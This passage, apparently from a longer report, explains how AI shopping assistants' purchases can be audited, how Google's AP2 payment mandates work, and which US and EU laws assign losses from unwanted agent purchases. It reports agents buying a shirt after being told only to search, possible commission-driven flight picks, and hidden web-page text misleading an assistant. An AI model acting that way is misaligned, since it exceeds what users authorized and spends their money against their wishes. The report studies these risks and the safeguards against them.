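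Even a full comparison wouldn't reveal why the assistant chose the flight, since Dana might have good reasons to prefer the expensive one. To find out, she would need to know which airlines pay the provider and look at many bookings together. Suppose one in five suitable flights to Chicago earns the provider a commission, and the assistant has picked such a flight on 9 of her last 20 trips. If commissions had no influence, the chance of 9 or more such picks would be only about 1%. That would be good reason to suspect the assistant, though not proof, because the airlines that pay might also have the most convenient flights.

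An auditor with access to the provider's instructions could find out by experiment whether the commission influences the assistant's recommendation. The auditor would give the assistant the same request many times, each time choosing at random which airline pays the commission, as Wu and colleagues did. If the assistant recommends an airline more often when that airline pays, the commission is influencing it. The auditor would also have to shuffle the order of the flights, because an assistant that tends to pick the first one listed could otherwise appear to favor a sponsor.

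## Payment mandates and the law: who answers for an unwanted purchase

An audit might show that a commission influenced which flight Dana's assistant booked, but it wouldn't get her money back. For a refund, she needs evidence of what she allowed the assistant to buy, and a rule that makes someone else bear the loss. Payment companies have made much more progress on the evidence than lawmakers have on the rule.

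In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a common format for such evidence. AP2 relies on mandates, which are signed, machine-readable records of what a user has authorized an assistant to buy. Google later donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that creates open standards. Google's stated reason, in *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, was to keep AP2 independent of any one platform. The FIDO Alliance has started its own standards work on agent payments, so the details may change.

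### Buying shoes while Dana is away

The running example in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* is a $199 pair of limited-edition gold sneakers. Suppose Dana wants a pair for her sister's birthday. She will be in a meeting when they go on sale, so she tells her assistant to buy a pair for no more than $200.

1. The assistant drafts two open mandates, which set limits on a purchase it hasn't made yet. The checkout mandate covers what it may buy and where. The payment mandate covers how much it may pay and with which card.
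2. A separate screen, called the trusted surface, shows Dana the drafts. Ordinary software runs this screen, because AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably stop attackers from tricking a language model. Dana approves with her fingerprint, and the software signs both mandates.
3. When the sale starts, the assistant fills a cart, and the shop signs a description of the contents and the price.
4. The assistant writes two closed mandates for this exact cart and signs them with its own digital key. The open mandates name that key, so a thief who copied them couldn't use them.
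5. The company that holds Dana's card details, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment against the payment mandate. If it passes, the company releases a token that can pay for this cart.
6. The shop checks the cart against the checkout mandate, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to the cart.
7. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt.

The closed mandates identify the cart by a hash, a short code computed from the shop's signed description. If anyone changes the price or the shoes afterward, the hash no longer matches. If Dana had been free during the sale, she could have skipped the open mandates and approved the finished cart herself.

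AP2 currently defines ten kinds of limit:

| Mandate | What the user can limit |
|---|---|
| Checkout | Which shops the assistant may use |
| Checkout | Which products it may buy, and how many |
| Payment | The lowest and highest amount |
| Payment | Who may receive the money |
| Payment | Which cards or accounts it may use |
| Payment | Which companies may initiate a bank payment |
| Payment | The earliest and latest payment date |
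| Payment | How often it may buy again, and how many times |
| Payment | The total budget for repeated purchases |
| Payment | Which checkout mandate the payment belongs to |

The checks are exact. For repeated purchases with a budget B, the nth payment passes only if

x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≤ B

where each x is the amount of one payment. If Dana sets a budget of $1,000 for household supplies and the assistant has spent $930, a $70 order passes and a $75 order fails.

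The product check requires the cart to fill every entry on the signed list and contain nothing else. Overlapping entries complicate this. Suppose one entry allows red or blue shoes, another allows only red, and the cart holds one pair of each. A program that used the red pair for the first entry would wrongly reject the cart, because the blue pair can't fill the second. AP2 therefore suggests an algorithm that finds the best way to match the whole cart to the whole list.

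### The checks pass, but the shoes don't fit

Dana's preference memory contains the line "women's 9", her own shoe size. The assistant uses that size for a gift to her sister, who wears a 7.

| Check | Signed limit | Purchase | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | Demo Merchant | Demo Merchant | Pass |
| Product | Gold sneaker, code for women's 9 | Gold sneaker, code for women's 9 | Pass |
| Quantity | 1 | 1 | Pass |
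| Amount | $0 to $200 | $199 | Pass |
| Time | Within one hour | Within one hour | Pass |

Dana could have noticed the size before she signed, but that would be difficult with AP2's sample mandate, which gives the size only in the long product code. The title is just "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold", so a screen that showed only titles wouldn't show the mistake.

AP2's records prove that a purchase fits the limits Dana signed, but not that she would be happy with it, because they contain neither her instruction ("for my sister's birthday") nor the stored memory that supplied the size. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* doesn't cover how the assistant works out the user's task. Once the signatures and hashes check out, the specification treats the mandates as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw", which proves authorization. Proving that the assistant understood Dana's preference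 would require comparing the signed limits with what she originally asked for.

AP2's documentation lists poor purchase decisions as a threat, for example when hidden text on a web page misleads the assistant. The protocol relies on the signed limits to contain the loss, so Dana can lose at most $200 on the sneakers. But a mandate for the Lisbon flights would have to allow at least $1,640, and none of the ten limits covers departure times or layovers. The product list could exclude the 5 a.m. flight, but only if Dana or the assistant thought to do so.

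Companies can define new limits, such as a maximum layover. If a shop doesn't recognize a limit, it has to treat the check as failed, and it can then ask Dana to approve the cart in person. This is a sensible default, because the shop asks about a preference it can't check instead of completing the purchase. It doesn't help with preferences Dana didn't think of when she signed. For those, the trusted surface would do better to show where each value came from, such as "Size: women's 9 (from your own past orders)", which would have exposed the mistake immediately. AP2's product entries have only a code and a title, with no field for a value's source.

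### A shirt that nobody asked to buy

In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), the researcher Aashis Luitel gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one. The shop can show an order from the user's account, the agent's provider can show the instruction, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records may be accurate, but Luitel criticizes the lack of any link between the charge and the task.

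AP2 would prevent some of these purchases. If the user had signed no mandate for a shirt, a shop that required one would refuse the order. The protection fails if the assistant still holds an older mandate that covers the shirt, because AP2 lets the assistant choose which mandate to use. It also fails if the assistant uses a saved card at an ordinary checkout, as Operator did when it bought Fowler's eggs. AP2 recommends the shortest practical expiry date and advises providers to let users manage their active mandates, which would reduce the risk from older mandates.

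Luitel wants the provider to keep the original request and turn it into limits that other companies can enforce, and wants the user to approve those limits before the agent starts. An investigator could then compare the request, "for my sister's birthday", with the limit, "women's 9". Sharing the request with the shop would reduce the user's privacy, however, and AP2 deliberately keeps users' conversations away from shops and shares only the parts of a mandate that a check requires. The provider could instead store the request and give the shop only its hash, which would later prove that nobody had altered the text.

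How useful the evidence is also depends on who holds it. Under AP2, the checkout records are supposed to come from the assistant or the shop, and the payment records from the assistant or the payment companies, but AP2 has no rules on how long they must keep them. In one of AP2's two ways of signing, the provider signs the mandate with its own key instead of Dana signing with hers. If she and the provider disagree about what she approved, the main evidence is the provider's own signed statement.

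A US Senate bill would address part of this. According to Fortune, Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records. It would also direct NIST, the federal standards agency, to identify or develop ways to verify that a user had delegated authority. It wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence from the user's request to the final charge.

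### Unauthorized, or only unwanted?

AP2 doesn't determine who pays for an unwanted purchase. In *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026), an agent loses a user's $10,000 by botching a currency conversion, and a group of researchers argues that nobody currently has to repay it. This is slightly too pessimistic for ordinary shopping, because US law protects card users. But that protection depends mainly on whether someone had authority to make the payment, which is what a mandate proves.

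Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from a consumer's account. It defines a transfer as unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit from it. If Dana's card is lost or stolen, her loss is limited to $50 when she tells the bank within two business days of learning the card is gone, and to $500 when she takes longer. She can lose more if she fails to report an unauthorized transfer within 60 days of the statement that shows it.

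There is an exception if Dana gives someone her card. That person's transfers count as authorized until she tells the bank to stop accepting them. The official commentary applies this even to a relative or colleague who spends more than she allowed. It is unclear how the rule applies to an assistant, because the regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organization. Dana would probably bear the loss whether the bank treated the assistant as her tool, so that she made the payment herself, or treated the assistant's provider as the person she gave her card to.

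Regulation Z limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50. The limit does not apply if whoever used the card had actual, implied or apparent authority to do so. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's own conduct makes it reasonable for others to believe that someone may act for her. She could easily create it by logging an assistant in to a shop where her card is saved.

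Regulation Z also lets Dana dispute a billing error within 60 days of the first statement that shows it. Billing errors include charges for goods that the shop didn't deliver as agreed. Dana has a good case if the shop sends a different shoe, but not if it sends the women's 9 that her assistant ordered, because that is what the shop agreed to deliver. She also has a separate right to raise complaints about a purchase with the card issuer, but this doesn't help much because it requires a valid complaint against the shop.

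| What happened | Debit card | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
| A thief takes over the assistant and buys a laptop | Probably unauthorized; the loss is limited if Dana reports it in time | Probably unauthorized; at most $50 |
| The assistant buys after Dana told it only to search | Unsettled, but the rule on exceeding authority favors the bank | Unsettled; may depend on apparent authority |
| The assistant buys the wrong size within its limits | Probably Dana's loss | Probably Dana's loss |
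| The shop sends a different product | No billing-error right under Regulation E | Billing error |

In a lawsuit over an allegedly unauthorized payment, federal law requires the bank or card issuer to prove that the payment was authorized. A valid mandate makes this much easier to prove. The mandate helps Dana if the purchase broke a limit she signed, but it is evidence against her if the assistant misunderstood her and stayed within the limits.

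### The right to undo a mistake

Another possible remedy is section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that every state except New York has adopted. It covers people who make a mistake while dealing with another party's automated system. Suppose Dana orders 11 pairs of shoes from a shop's website when she meant to order one, and the site gives her no chance to review the order. She can avoid the contract if, on learning of the error, she promptly tells the shop, follows its reasonable instructions for returning the shoes, and hasn't used or benefited from them. The shop can't remove this right in its terms.

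The section fits an assistant's purchase badly because it covers an error "made by the individual", and here the assistant chose the size. Dana could argue that approving the mandate was her own error, but she made it on the assistant's screen, and her contract is with the shop. Most shops also show a page for reviewing the order, which probably counts as a chance to correct the mistake even though only the assistant saw it. Under section 14 of the same law, two automated systems can form a contract without any person reviewing it.

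Where section 10 gives no special right, the ordinary law of mistake applies. Courts are generally reluctant to release someone from a contract for a mistake that the other side had no reason to suspect. A mistaken order for one pair of women's size 9 shoes looks normal to the seller, so it would be harder to undo than an order for 900 pairs.

In practice, Dana should send the shoes back. No general federal rule lets US consumers return online purchases just because they don't want them, so she depends on the shop's policy. In AP2's example, the cart the shop signs includes a 30-day return policy, which makes it hard for the shop to dispute the policy later. In the EU, online shoppers can usually withdraw from a purchase within 14 days without giving a reason.

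Flight purchases are harder to undo, but a US Department of Transportation rule gives Dana some protection. For bookings made at least a week before departure, an airline must either hold the fare without payment for 24 hours or let the customer cancel within 24 hours without penalty. If the assistant booked Lisbon directly with an airline that allows cancellation, she could recover the whole $1,640 by noticing the layover and cancelling within that time. An accurate notice with the flight times would then help her far more than a perfect audit trail she reads in July.

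### What the courts haven't decided

PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarizes an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz and describes the basic question of liability as wide open. The regulations predate these assistants, and no reported US decision appears to have answered several questions that matter to Dana:

- Is a payment unauthorized if the assistant had access to the card but disobeyed an instruction not to buy?
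- Does the answer change if a stranger's hidden text on a web page caused the purchase?
- Is the assistant legally Dana's tool, or does its provider act for her?
- Can an assistant's misunderstanding count as the user's own error under section 10?

The firm expects courts to ask who authorized an agent's conduct rather than treat the agent as a legal actor of its own. One court has let discrimination claims proceed against the software company Workday on the theory that its screening tool acted as an agent of the employers who used it. That suggests a provider can be directly liable, although the case concerned job applicants, not customers. Users could also claim that an assistant was defective or that its developer didn't warn them of its limits. A California law in force since January 2026 stops companies that develop, modify or use an AI system from arguing that the AI itself caused the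 harm. The law doesn't make every mistake the provider's fault, and few people would sue over a purchase as small as a $199 pair of shoes.

A shop may also be able to block the assistant. In March 2026, a federal court temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent from logging in to users' Amazon accounts. The users had asked it to log in, but the court held that it also needed Amazon's permission. By June, the case was before the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. If the ruling stands, a user's signed mandate won't be enough to give an assistant access to a shop that refuses it.

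### Model rules that would protect the buyer

The European Law Institute has drafted rules for this problem. The institute is an independent non-profit that makes recommendations on European law (*EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision-Making (ADM)*), so its rules bind nobody unless a legislature enacts them or a contract includes them. Its members adopted the current set in April 2025. The 25 articles cover the design and supply of assistants, the contracts they make, and suppliers' liability to third parties (*ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025).

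The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) explains the most relevant articles. Article 6 requires suppliers to build in a confirmation step or a chance to object, or else to let consumers opt out entirely. A chance to object is weaker than confirmation because silence counts as agreement, which is also why the time limit in Electric Elves caused trouble. Articles 12 and 15 deal with conflicts of interest and require suppliers to warn users about traders the suppliers know to be problematic.

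An earlier draft principle from the institute, included in slides from the University of Reading (2023), would let consumers set an assistant's parameters and require suppliers to disclose the preset ones. This would help Dana most with defaults she never chose, such as sorting flights by price first.

Under Article 22, the most far-reaching of these provisions, an assistant's actions might not count as the consumer's own if the consumer couldn't reasonably have expected them. The user who asked for a shirt search would have a strong case. Dana's case is less clear, because using a stored shoe size for a gift is a fairly predictable error.

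If the contract doesn't bind the consumer, the shop may be left with a returned shoe or an empty airline seat. At the same event, the law professor Sophia Tang questioned whether that is fair to traders. She also worried that some of the liability rules would burden suppliers enough to discourage innovation. Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official, praised the project but also thought some provisions might go too far. Their concern is reasonable for a shop that received a valid order and had no way of knowing about the mistake, but much weaker for the supplier, which designed the assistant and can spread the losses across many customers.

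The rules may reach consumers through contracts before any law adopts them. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants* describes a follow-on project to write standard terms for businesses to use, due to run until March 2027.

### Rights over the record

If Dana lived in the EU, its data protection law, the GDPR, would already bind the companies that handle her data. Article 22 of the GDPR (unrelated to the institute's Article 22) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

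A purchase has a legal effect because it obliges Dana to pay, but it is less clear that she is "subject to" a decision she asked her own assistant to make. A provider would also argue that she consented, or that choosing products is the service she signed up for. The article applies more clearly to decisions that other companies make about her, such as when a lender's software refuses her credit at the checkout. If she meaningfully considers a purchase before approving it, the decision isn't solely automated and the article doesn't apply. That argument is weaker if she approves without looking, and judging by Anthropic's figures on permission requests, many approvals would be of that kind.

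Her other GDPR rights don't depend on this argument. She can ask for a copy of her personal data, have inaccurate data corrected and, in many circumstances, have data erased. Where Article 22 applies, she can also get meaningful information about the logic of the decision. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2025 that this means an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied, so a complex formula isn't enough. California residents can ask larger companies to disclose, correct or delete their personal information, including inferences drawn about them.

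These rights help when a record is wrong or outdated. They help less with the birthday present, because the note "women's 9" is accurate. Dana needs to limit the note to shoes for herself, and a right to correct false data doesn't clearly entitle her to do that.

### What companies promised by late 2026

Card networks and banks have mostly offered ways to control spending and have made few promises to refund mistakes. KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* reports that Visa was building payment systems for agents with spending limits and approval controls. It also reports that Bank of America, Capital One, ING and other banks warned users to be careful about the permissions they grant, because users may have to pay for a purchase if they authorized an assistant that then misunderstood them.

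PayPal says accountability under AP2 rests with real-world entities "such as the user, merchant or the issuer", not with the agent. Those examples leave out the assistant's provider, the company best placed to prevent the assistant from misreading the user. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT agent's safeguards have limits, but the warning doesn't include an offer to reimburse users for unwanted purchases.

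American Express seems to have gone further. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, published in November 2026, names it as the only credit card provider that protects customers against incorrect AI purchases. The article doesn't give the conditions, so Dana would need to find out whether the protection covers any assistant or only approved ones, and whether a purchase that met every limit she signed can count as incorrect.

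For everyone else, Kiplinger recommends giving an assistant read-only access, or a separate account with a small balance and real-time alerts. The small balance limits spending like a mandate's price cap, but works even if the shop doesn't support AP2. If Dana kept $250 in such an account, the assistant could buy the wrong sneakers but not four tickets to Lisbon, provided the bank declined payments above the balance.
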